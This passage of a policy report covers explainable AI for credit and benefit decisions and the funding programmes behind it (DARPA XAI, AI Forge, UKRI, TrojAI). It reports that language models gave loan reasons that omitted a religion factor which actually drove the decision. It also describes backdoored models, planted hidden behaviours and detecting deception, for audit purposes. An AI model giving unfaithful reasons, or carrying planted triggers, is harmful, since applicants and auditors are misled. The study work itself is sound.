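A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent enquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had wrongly recorded the applicant's use of existing credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry, even though correcting it would remove the largest penalty.

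Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example, but it would miss factors that overlap, such as two that each trigger the same penalty.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle which ranking is right. It requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons but does not define "principal" for factors that interact. A practical answer would be to calculate both rankings and name every factor near the top of either. Some notices would be longer, but a missing reason harms an applicant more than an extra one does, provided that the model used the extra one.

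### When a language model makes the decision

A language model can write a fluent refusal letter, and neither European nor American law forbids this, but the letter must give the actual reasons for the refusal. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a model rarely cited religion even when changing the applicant's religion reversed the decision. A lender that copied such reasoning into its letter could omit a reason that the law forbids it to use and requires it to disclose.

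As with benefit decisions that follow fixed rules, it would be safer to use the language model only to extract the facts, and a readable formula to make the decision. The lender could then take the principal reasons for the notice from the formula.

### Methods that fit each duty

The next table rates the main methods against the wording of each law and by how faithful each method is to the model. "Yes" means the method could probably meet the duty by itself, "partly" that it needs other evidence, and "no" that a lender should not rely on it. The ratings for Article 86 assume that the lender separately explains what its staff did. A court could disagree with some of the ratings, particularly for counterfactuals, which the Court of Justice came close to endorsing. Whatever the method, before sending the letter the lender should change each stated reason in the model, together with any other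 reason that might interact with it, and check the effect.

| Method | GDPR: procedure actually applied | Article 13: output that deployers can interpret | Article 86: main elements of the decision | Regulation B: principal reasons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short readable model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still needs a rule for ranking reasons |
| Shapley values against a barely approved applicant | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Can rank interacting factors too low |
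| Conditional Shapley values | No | Partly | No | No | Can name an input that the model ignores |
| LIME | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Ranking can depend on the size of the neighbourhood |
| Counterfactual explanations | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Can leave out important inputs |
| A language model's written reasons | No | Partly | No | No | Can omit what caused the decision |
| Internal features and circuits | No | Partly | No | No | Too technical for applicants, and analysts can find different circuits |

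## What public research programmes have paid for

The law requires lenders and public offices to explain decisions about individuals, but the best-known public research programmes on explainable AI have had other aims. DARPA, the US defence research agency, first funded research into explanations that intelligence analysts and drone operators could use. It now plans to fund research that would make large AI systems understandable enough for national security work. The UK's latest funding call is for speculative science. The explanation method that one American bank proposed for its refusal notices draws more on work funded by ordinary research grants than on work from any of these programmes.

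### DARPA's XAI programme

DARPA drew up its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software. The 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, offered contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants. DARPA promised on its programme page, which has the same title, that the programme would end with a library of software that defence and commercial developers could build on.

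DARPA paid 11 teams from universities and companies to develop explanation methods. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Charles River Analytics, a company that led one of the 11 teams, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million. Eleven contracts of that size would total nearly $90 million, but the contracts may have differed widely in size.

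The programme started from the assumption that accurate models are hard to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a chart that puts deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. They call the chart "notional", meaning that it plots no measurements. Rudin reprinted it in her case for readable models and labelled it fictional. Results on the home-equity credit data are evidence against the assumption, since a readable model was nearly as accurate as the best black box.

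DARPA hoped to improve on this supposed trade-off in three ways:

- **Deep explanation:** change a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or train a second network to explain it.
- **Interpretable models:** find new kinds of model with a structure that people can follow.
- **Model induction:** run experiments on a black box and infer a simpler model that approximates it, as LIME does.

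Readable models had a place in the programme, but a short points table would be little use for most of the problems DARPA chose. Five teams worked on data analysis, such as finding events in large collections of video, three on autonomous systems such as drones, and three on both. They tested their methods on photographs, cooking videos, social media posts, driving simulators and games such as StarCraft II. None of the listed test problems was a decision about credit or benefits. David Gunning, who managed the programme at the time, told TechTalks that DARPA likes technology that is good for everybody, but that there were "certainly significant defense needs for this" (*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019).

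### Three of the methods it produced

Rutgers University's team explained a model by showing people well-chosen examples. Its method, Bayesian teaching, treats the user as a learner who revises their beliefs after each example. In its simplest form, the chance of showing an example D is

P(show D) ∝ P(learner reaches the model's conclusion | D)

Suppose a loan officer thinks two rules are equally likely. One approves everybody with a steady income, and the other, which is the real one, also requires a clean payment record. An approved customer with both fits either rule, so this example leaves the officer's belief in the real rule at 50%. A refused customer with a steady income and a missed payment rules out the wrong rule and raises the figure to 100%, so the method would show this customer twice as often. But the refused customer also has a new account, like every customer in the lender's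 records who has missed a payment. The officer could not learn from any example in those records that the model uses the payment record and not the age of the account.

The Rutgers team and GE Healthcare used such examples to explain how a model recognised a collapsed lung in medical images. Matt Turek, who later managed the programme, reported in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself. This would help a radiologist anticipate the algorithm's mistakes, but it does not show that the examples led to better diagnoses.

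A team at the University of California, Berkeley used explanations to correct a model's errors. Its technique, Guided Zoom, finds the evidence behind a prediction, such as the part of a photograph that the network relied on, and compares it with the evidence the network learned from in training. A poor match suggests a mistake. The technique improved accuracy on three sets of photographs in which the classes look very alike:

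| Photographs | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The gains are small, but they show that work on explanations can raise accuracy. They do not settle the argument with Rudin, because the network is still a black box and her claim is mainly about tabular data.

Carnegie Mellon University's team built a tool for finding backdoors in models. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data, so that the model gives a wrong answer when a picture contains a particular mark. The tool generates altered pictures that show roughly what the mark might look like, and the user tests the likely candidates on the model. Turek reports that in September 2020 a person with this tool did better than the best automated systems alone. The team also found that exploiting the backdoor doesn't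 require the exact mark, so people other than the original attacker could use it. Of the three methods, this is the closest to an auditor's work, because the user checks each suspected mark by running the model.

### What the programme learned about users

DARPA insisted on testing explanations with people. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the first round of experiments: a system without its explanations, the same system with them, the same system with partial explanations, and an ordinary black box. Comparing the first two shows what the explanations add to the predictions. But each team picked its own task within DARPA's two problem areas, so the results could not show which team's method was best.

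By July 2021 the studies had involved about 12,700 people. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment without supervision, for instance on a crowdwork site, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Turek lists the main lessons:

- People prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that don't.
- An explanation improves performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need it.
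- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- The measurements can change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice increases their trust well beyond what explanations achieve.

The third lesson conflicts with the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explaining the AI's answer usually made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Turek gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how strong his evidence is. He also cites a May 2019 report on the programme's first phase, which suggests that some of the lessons predate its later, longer phase. The warning about mental effort fits better with other research, such as the flat-price experiments, in which people who could see a model's coefficients overlooked an obvious error.

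The lesson about advice came from research on self-driving cars at Berkeley. Users gave the car rules in plain language, which added knowledge it had not learned from its training data. Turek reports that this improved both safety and trust. The loan officer might similarly tell the model to disregard the age of an account. That may be more useful than an explanation of how the age affected the decision, provided somebody checks that the model does disregard it.

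In a retrospective on the programme, Gunning, Turek and two colleagues concluded that explainable AI has no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also reported evidence that making a system explainable can improve its performance, though not always. This partly departs from the chart with which the programme began.

### Which XAI results are still in use

The promised software library is still available to developers through XAITK. Kitware, a company that was part of the Berkeley team, maintains the library's package for saliency maps and has adapted it for a set of tools that the US Defense Department uses to test AI. The Pentagon's office for operational testing featured the programme on its website, in DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a year after the research ended. The tool for finding backdoors led to a joint effort with TrojAI, an IARPA programme on sabotaged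 models. IARPA is the research agency of the US intelligence services.

The methods that civilian developers use most are harder to credit to the programme. Raytheon BBN's team used Grad-CAM, which Sarpong and Commey still list for images in 2026, but it was published before the XAI contracts began. LIME, which Gunning and Aha cite as an early example of model induction, was also published before then.

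Regulatory transparency was at most a secondary aim. Turek lists regulators among the people who need explanations and says they want decisions to be defensible and meet legal requirements. But Gunning and Aha define the programme's target as the end user, who relies on a system's recommendations or actions. Turek's summary mentions the work with GE Healthcare and IARPA, but no regulator, technical standard or public service that had adopted a result.

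### AI Forge

DARPA's new programme, AI Forge, concentrates on larger models and gives researchers much less time. The White House called for it in a July 2025 plan, and DARPA developed it with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and resisting attacks.

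NSF says the programme is meant to close the gap between commercial AI and the needs of national security. The government sponsors are NSF, NIST's centre, and military and intelligence organisations, with no consumer, health or financial regulator among them.

The five interpretability challenges in DARPA's guide correspond closely to problems with current methods:

- **Causes inside the model.** Many methods show only that a feature and an answer go together. DARPA wants testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress.
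- **Failures that build up slowly.** Researchers should trace a failure back through a long series of interactions without access to the model's internals.
- **Automatic explanations.** Experts cannot analyse every model by hand, but DARPA warns that software may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives". It wants continuous checks alongside the explanations.
- **Agents.** An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools. An operator needs to know why it took a whole sequence of actions, not only why it wrote a particular word.
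- **Scientific discovery.** People need ways to check the results of AI systems that know more than human experts do.

Civilian auditors share several of these problems. A data protection authority that cannot see inside a supplier's model would welcome a reliable way to trace its failures from outside. But a military operator mainly needs to predict what a system will do, so research that succeeds on DARPA's terms would not necessarily give a refused applicant the plain-language reasons they need for one past decision.

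DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that the agency sent to universities in June, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year, with several awards each year. The lead researchers should be American citizens or permanent residents. Universities also have to share the resulting intellectual property with the other participants, preferably under an open-source licence. Such a licence could let regulators use and inspect the software without paying for it.

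DARPA received nearly 130 responses. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the first round in *About AI Forge*. Each university could submit one short proposal on one challenge. A governing council then chose which teams to invite to a pitch day and selected the winners, and a nonprofit, Riverside Research, negotiates the contracts. Each project's budget was limited to $1.5 million, half the $3 million DARPA had mentioned in June. Teams had to list their computing needs separately, and the organisers provide the computing power through the cloud. This access matters for interpretability research because universities seldom have the hardware to study the largest models.

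In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects and no published results. The first round has since closed to applications. Its projects have 12 months to finish, so even those that started immediately are unlikely to report results before autumn 2027.

DARPA had said it would update the challenges every six months, and it changed them before there were any results to learn from. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round, down from 15. Only two are on interpretability, one on predicting failures and the other on establishing what caused them. The work on scientific results has moved to a new research area called AI assurance, which also covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Automatic explanations and agents no longer have their own interpretability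 challenges, although researchers could study both under the two broader ones.

Revising the list often makes sense in a field that moves this fast, but it favours teams that can start quickly over those that want to spend years on one hard problem. A university whose proposal fails can try again in a later round only if its idea still fits the new list.

AI Forge has one route to civilian rules that XAI lacked, because NIST develops standards and its AI centre helped design the programme. DARPA names common standards and credible benchmarks among its measures of success. These would support decisions about whether to deploy AI in national security, so a bank regulator would have to adapt them.

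### The British call for speculative research

The UK chose to fund many small projects. *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a call from UKRI, the country's main public research funder, offers up to £10 million over two years for research that could greatly improve the explainability of future AI systems. A project can cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80%, or £482,000. The money would cover about 20 projects of that size, or more if some are smaller. Applications closed on 20 October 2026, and the projects start on 1 February 2027.

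The next table compares project funding in the three programmes. The XAI figure is the value of one team's contract, while the other two are the most a project could receive.

| Project | Public money | Length | Money per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles River Analytics, XAI | About $8 million | 4 years | About $2 million |
| AI Forge, first round | $1.5 million | 1 year | $1.5 million |
| UK call | £482,000 | 2 years | £241,000 |

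The British projects are even smaller than they look, because the researchers must pay for computing out of the grant. About £240,000 a year might support two or three researchers and experiments on modestly sized public models, but probably not extensive work on the largest ones.

UKRI doesn't require projects to produce a new AI model or a company within two years, or to reach all of their goals. It says that a failed approach can still teach other researchers something. But it rejects incremental work and the continuation of existing projects.

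UKRI's examples of research within scope include post-hoc explanations such as counterfactuals, mechanistic interpretability, models whose form people can follow, studies of chains of thought and tool use, and better estimates of uncertainty. It also accepts research on how different audiences understand explanations, if the project is mainly technical.

UKRI will not fund projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics. This follows from its aim of changing the technology, but it excludes research that could supply some of the missing evidence. An experiment on whether people can find planted errors in refusals would probably count as social science, as would a study of which explanations a court accepts. A team could include a lawyer or a psychologist, but only to support technical work.

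Applicants also review each other's proposals. Each proposal gets up to eight reviews, which determine its rank without a panel of outside experts. UKRI arranges the reviews so that nobody's scores can affect the rank of their own proposal. Peer review by applicants is fast, and the reviewers will know the subject. But it leaves out officials from regulators and benefit offices, who might recognise a useful idea that looks dull to a researcher.

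UKRI says that concerns about transparency, safety, bias and accountability have begun to hold back trust, regulation and the use of AI, and it lists public decision-making among the high-stakes uses. Regulation is therefore one reason for the funding, but no project has to help a regulator or meet a legal duty. The call is a UKRI pilot, which it hopes to follow with others if budgets allow. UKRI will survey the teams three months after they start and ask for reports after each year, so the first full reports are due in early 2028.

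### Ordinary grants and a European project

Some of the most widely used explanation methods came from funding not set aside for explainable AI. In their paper on SHAP, Lundberg and Lee thank American health funders and NSF, which provided research grants and a graduate fellowship. Lee's laboratory worked mainly on biology and medicine. In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues thank the US Office of Naval Research and a research centre that DARPA helped to sponsor. Both papers appeared before any XAI team had reported results.

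SHAP also came closer to use in regulated decisions than anything in Turek's summary of XAI. Wells Fargo's researchers proposed using Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, to choose the reasons given on refusal notices. NSF deserves only part of the credit, since the mathematics is much older and others developed the version the bank chose. The method reached lending through the bank's own research, without a regulator's endorsement.

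The European Research Council, which funds basic research in the EU, supported a project that did address the law. Fosca Giannotti, an Italian computer scientist, has led the project, also called XAI, since 2019. It has an advanced grant, normally worth up to €2.5 million over five years, or roughly a third of Charles River Analytics' contract. Its plan included a legal and ethical framework for explanations that referred to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

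One of the project's documented results is an improved version of LORE, a method that explains a single decision with rules. LORE creates artificial cases similar to the real one, some with the same decision and some with a different one, and fits a small decision tree to the model's answers. It then reads two kinds of rule from the tree. For the example applicant, they might be:

- The lender refuses applicants who have a steady income and a missed payment.
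- The lender would approve this applicant with a clean payment record.

The first rule gives the grounds for the refusal, and the second is a counterfactual. Together they come closer than either alone to what the Court of Justice later asked for in the phone-contract case, because the applicant learns which data mattered and what would have changed the result. The artificial cases can also include a new account with a clean record, which the lender's own data lack, so the tree can show that the account's age makes no difference. As with LIME, though, the rules describe an approximation of the model near one applicant, and the lender would still have to check them against the model.

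## What more public money could and could not achieve

Lenders need good ways to check whether explanations match their models, but few would pay to develop a test that competitors could use for free. This is the main economic argument for public funding, and it applies more to shared tests and open tools than to explanation methods in general.

### Why firms underinvest in shared tests

Search technology had a similar problem around 1990. Researchers tested their methods on small collections of documents. The largest in common use held about 12,000, while real systems might have to search hundreds of thousands. A firm that built a bigger collection would have paid the whole cost and shared the benefit with its rivals. In 1992 NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which supplied about 750,000 documents, a set of queries, and a record of which documents were relevant to each query.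 Researchers could try their methods on the same material and compare the results at a yearly workshop.

Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, put the programme's cost at about $29 million from 1991 to 2009. They estimated that each dollar brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The lower figure covers only the organisations that answered their survey, and the higher one extrapolates to others in the field. Neither includes the time that better search engines saved the public. But both estimates depend on researchers' opinions of what TREC was worth to them, and most of the American respondents had attended its workshops. The study is good evidence that a shared test can pay for itself, but it doesn't show what return a test of explanations would bring.

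A similar collection for explanations would contain models, cases, and a record of which inputs each model relies on. A bank might build one for itself but would have little reason to publish it. Suppliers have a conflict of interest because they can choose tests that favour their products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it, and that demand for neutral measurement is growing.

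In a policy memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists asks the US government to fund more research, sign research agreements with AI companies, and prefer interpretable systems when agencies buy AI. The Federation gives no cost for these proposals and acknowledges that interpretability research has attracted scepticism. To apply the purchasing preference, agencies would also have to rank systems by how well people understand them. The Federation suggests that NIST could develop the metrics, but warns that this may be premature. Shared metrics should come before the purchasing preference, because without them agencies would have to rely on suppliers' claims that their systems are interpretable.

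### What companies and foundations already pay for

Private investors are putting a lot of money into interpretability. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). It later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The second round is roughly ten times the size of the UK's latest funding call. But Goodfire's investors expect a return, and part of the first round was for a platform that the company develops with its customers.

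Foundations make smaller grants to universities and nonprofits. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* programme funds research on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years (Schmidt Sciences, *Request for Proposals*, 2026). The programme includes a competition in which teams must find deception without knowing what form it takes. Schmidt Sciences also has a broader call on trustworthy AI, which offers up to $5 million per project. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* includes interpretability benchmarks in the research it covers. Mace AI, a security company, is paying for one doctoral student at the University of Virginia (UVA School of Data Science, *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*, 2026).

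Nearly all of this money is for work on large neural networks, especially language models. It will probably do little to help a benefit office find out whether a readable model could do its job or whether claimants can use its letters. Public funders could add the most by supporting work on questions like these.

### Objections to spending more

Companies lead the research on the largest models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier laboratory now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. Public programmes would struggle to match those teams at inventing methods. But Axios adds that the companies also decide when to report worrying behaviour. Outsiders can test explanations for much less than it costs to develop a frontier model.

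*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes investigations of thousands of unexpected behaviours in models with public parameters, at about $1 to $2 each. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program that picks a random number. It said the result would be between 2 and 9, when the program could return anything from 2 to 11. An AI agent suspected that the program's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and changed them to "a" and "b". The error then fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. A thousand investigations like this would cost a regulator about $1,000 to $2,000 in computing fees, plus staff time. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so companies already contribute to open testing, but a regulator cannot count on them to continue.

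Academics often lack access to the largest models. TrojAI, the American intelligence programme on sabotaged models, could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the parameters of LLaMA in February 2023. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the gaps in the programme's evaluations. DARPA intends AI Forge to give universities access to frontier models. Models for credit and benefit decisions are rarely too large to study, since researchers can train most models for tabular data on an ordinary computer, but they need the owner's permission to examine the model in use.

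A more serious objection is that outcome testing, which measures how often a system is wrong and whom its errors affect, may protect people better than explanations do. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) cites Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google. He argued that people also explain their own decisions poorly, and that watching a system's outputs over time is a better way to judge it.

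Amsterdam's experience supports him. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate. It was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, which left out gender, nationality and age. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register promised that the system would show which data had led it to flag an application. The city also measured who was more likely to face an unjustified investigation:

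| Who or what flagged the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First version of the model | Other nationals and men |
| Model after the city reweighted its training data | Dutch and other nationals about equally |
| The same model in a live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The model flagged more people instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, so the city stopped the project. Nobody could have learned these results from the model's graphs alone, because they depended on how the model would perform on new applicants. In Sweden, the social insurance agency suspended an AI model for detecting benefit fraud after journalists found it discriminatory and the data protection authority intervened (Computer Weekly, *Swedish welfare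 authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*).

But outcome tests deal with groups, and a refused claimant has to contest a single decision. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) argues that people whom a system automatically denies benefits need to know how it made its calculation in order to appeal. A model with equal error rates across groups still makes errors, and those rates don't show a claimant that the office recorded their income wrongly. A readable model also makes outside testing easier. After Amsterdam released Smart Check, reporters could make up a welfare applicant and see how the model would score them. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the investigation, published its code and data so that others could check the analysis. An agency that can afford only one kind of work should test outcomes, because a clear explanation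 does little to help someone whom a bad system has refused.

Mohammadi and colleagues themselves object that a legal duty to explain may do more harm than good. In their economic model, two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as loans, to customers who differ in how much they value quality and explanations. If each firm can choose whether to explain its decisions, the two can differ in what they offer. This can help them avoid a price war and may also suit more customers. A duty to explain everything can leave firms and customers worse off.

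They also find that mandates often make society better off, so their result is a warning about badly chosen mandates. The model leaves out the cost of adopting explanation methods and monitoring compliance, which would make real mandates more expensive. But it also assumes that customers can switch to another firm, which a benefit claimant usually can't do. Europe and the United States already have duties to explain, and research that made those duties cheaper to meet would weaken this objection.

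### What only law can settle

More research will not settle what counts as a reason for refusal. Researchers can calculate how many refusal notices would change if lenders ranked interacting factors differently, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of ranking also depends on the institution's needs and on value judgements. The regulator could settle this by stating which applicants lenders should use for comparison and how lenders should treat factors that matter only together.

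Trade secrets are also a matter for law, but a government can avoid many disputes over them by requiring disclosure in the contract when it buys a system. That would be a more practical use of its purchasing power than the preference the Federation of American Scientists proposes, because nobody would have to rank systems by interpretability.

Auditors need access to a system before any of their methods are useful. In response to a public records request, Amsterdam gave reporters several versions of Smart Check and data on how it had scored real applicants. The Markup reports that in many other places, outsiders don't even know which inputs benefit fraud detection systems use. A regulator with excellent testing software would be no better off without the right to run the model.

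### What no budget can change

Given Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, a funder should be wary of any proposal to use SHAP values or integrated gradients alone to predict reliably how changing one input would affect a score.

Another limit is that many models can be equally good. No analysis of the example lender's existing records, however well funded, can show whether missed payments or new accounts make borrowers riskier. The law can require the lender to explain the model it used, but the choice between the models remains partly arbitrary until the lender has different records.

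Definitions of fairness can also be impossible to satisfy together. Amsterdam wanted unjustified investigations to fall equally on different groups. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, of which 200 contain serious errors in the first group and 100 in the second. A model flags half of the faulty applications in each group and 10% of the sound ones. Sound applications are then equally likely to be flagged in both groups. But 100 of the 180 flagged applications in the first group are faulty (56%), compared with only 50 of the 140 in the second (36%). The second group could fairly complain that most of its flagged applications are sound. An explanation can reveal this conflict, but somebody still has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

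### A public test with known answers

Research could do more about the lack of trusted tests. NIST, or a European institute, could run a yearly competition to explain models whose workings the organisers know. Some would be small credit and benefit models with correlated inputs, like the loan formula. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) presents a way to construct correct explanations of individual predictions from tabular data, whereas earlier approaches relied on the importance of each input across the whole dataset. The competition would also include language models with planted behaviour, such as a tendency to refuse applicants who mention a particular religion.

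The competition would produce a public library of models, a hidden set of models for scoring, and a ranking of explanation methods. NIST could use the results in its guidance, and the European standards bodies could cite them in the missing standards for high-risk systems.

TrojAI has already shown that such a competition is feasible. NIST trained models with and without backdoors, ran each team's detection software on hidden models, and published a leaderboard. Reese and colleagues found that the software often overfitted to one round. In a round on language models, the four best entries separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly on the official test. When the organisers tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less consistently, at least one of the four did little better than guessing.

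How the organisers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In the same round, probes of the models' internal activity scored 0.998 on average (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) when training had placed the harmful response immediately after the trigger phrase, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Sometimes the planted behaviour barely appears. *AuditBench*, a public collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, is the closest existing library to what a regulator would need. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of its models and found that only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of the relevant responses and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

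The competition would have failed if methods that did well on planted behaviour were useless on behaviour that arises naturally. There are already signs of this. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, all of which had helped investigators find planted behaviour. An AI agent had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter a model's natural behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the conversation alone. The organisers should therefore include natural cases from the start and check them by changing the prompt. They should also test whether methods help an investigator, because *AuditBench* (2026) found that tools that did well on their own often failed to help an AI agent conduct an audit.

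TREC cost about $1.5 million a year on average, in 2009 dollars. More recently, the federal Technology Modernization Fund invested $10 million in NIST's broader work on AI evaluation tools and standards, and NIST had committed about $6.2 million of it (*Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*). The organisers would have to keep replacing the models. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with the search companies' own.

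### A standard check for refusal notices

A regulator could pay a small team of statisticians, lawyers and consumer advocates to write a specification for checking the reasons on a refusal notice. The team would decide which altered applications to run through the model, which results support the stated reasons, and how to combine those results. For credit, it might compare refused applicants with those who only just qualified, and require lenders to change factors together as well as one at a time. The team would publish the specification with free software and worked examples, including cases where two factors matter only in combination.

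The CFPB could adopt the specification in its official interpretation of Regulation B. The European standards bodies could adapt it for Article 13 of the AI Act.

To test the specification, the regulator could give two separate teams the same model and the same 1,000 refused applications. If the teams often named different principal reasons, the specification would be too vague. It would also fail if a notice could meet it while naming an input that the model ignores. Agreement between the teams would not prove that the specification was good. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a measure can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so applicants and lenders should be able to comment on the specification's choices before the regulator adopts them.

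No comparable project has a documented cost. Schmidt Sciences offers $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research, which is a rough guide to what a team of this size might need, though it would not cover a regulator's consultation.

### Readable models in public services

A benefit office could build a readable model and the most accurate black box it can, then compare both with its caseworkers on new applications. Neither model's output should affect anyone's case during the trial. The office would publish the code, the error rates for different groups, and the accuracy lost by choosing the readable model. Its managers could then decide whether to use either model, and the national data protection authority would have evidence to judge a later request to use a black box.

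Amsterdam estimated that it had spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, but warned that the total was uncertain because existing staff had done much of the work. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. In internal tests, Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but this advantage disappeared in the live pilot. A new project should therefore budget for a trial on new cases and not rely on old ones. Smart Check also learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could have picked up any prejudice among the investigators.

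The choice of task matters as much as the choice of model. A council representing Amsterdam's welfare recipients called Smart Check disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why the city did not look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would be a better first project, because a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary letter, while one by Smart Check could lead to an unannounced home visit.

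The office should decide in advance when to stop. For a model used to find unclaimed benefits, the office could stop if the model found no more eligible people than caseworkers did for the same effort, or missed eligible people in one group much more often than in others.

### Field trials with refused applicants

A lender or benefit office could test whether better explanations help people correct mistakes. It would randomly send refused applicants either its usual letter or a new one that also states how each important fact affected the result and which changes would have reversed it. Both letters would have to meet legal requirements. Researchers would count how many people in each group found a real error in their file and got the decision changed.

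The results would include the size of the effect and, if the new letter worked, a template that other organisations could copy. The CFPB could use it to revise its sample forms, and a benefits agency could adopt it directly.

Such a trial needs a lot of people, because most refusals probably don't result from errors in the file. If 5% of people who receive the usual letter get their decision corrected, researchers would need about 2,200 people per letter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. A national agency could manage this alone, but small lenders would have to run the trial together.

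The new letter would have failed if people said they understood it better but corrected no more errors. It might also do harm by encouraging appeals that have no chance of success, so the researchers should count those too. No trial of this kind has a documented cost. Much would depend on whether the organisation already records why it changes decisions on appeal, which a funder should find out before committing to a full trial.
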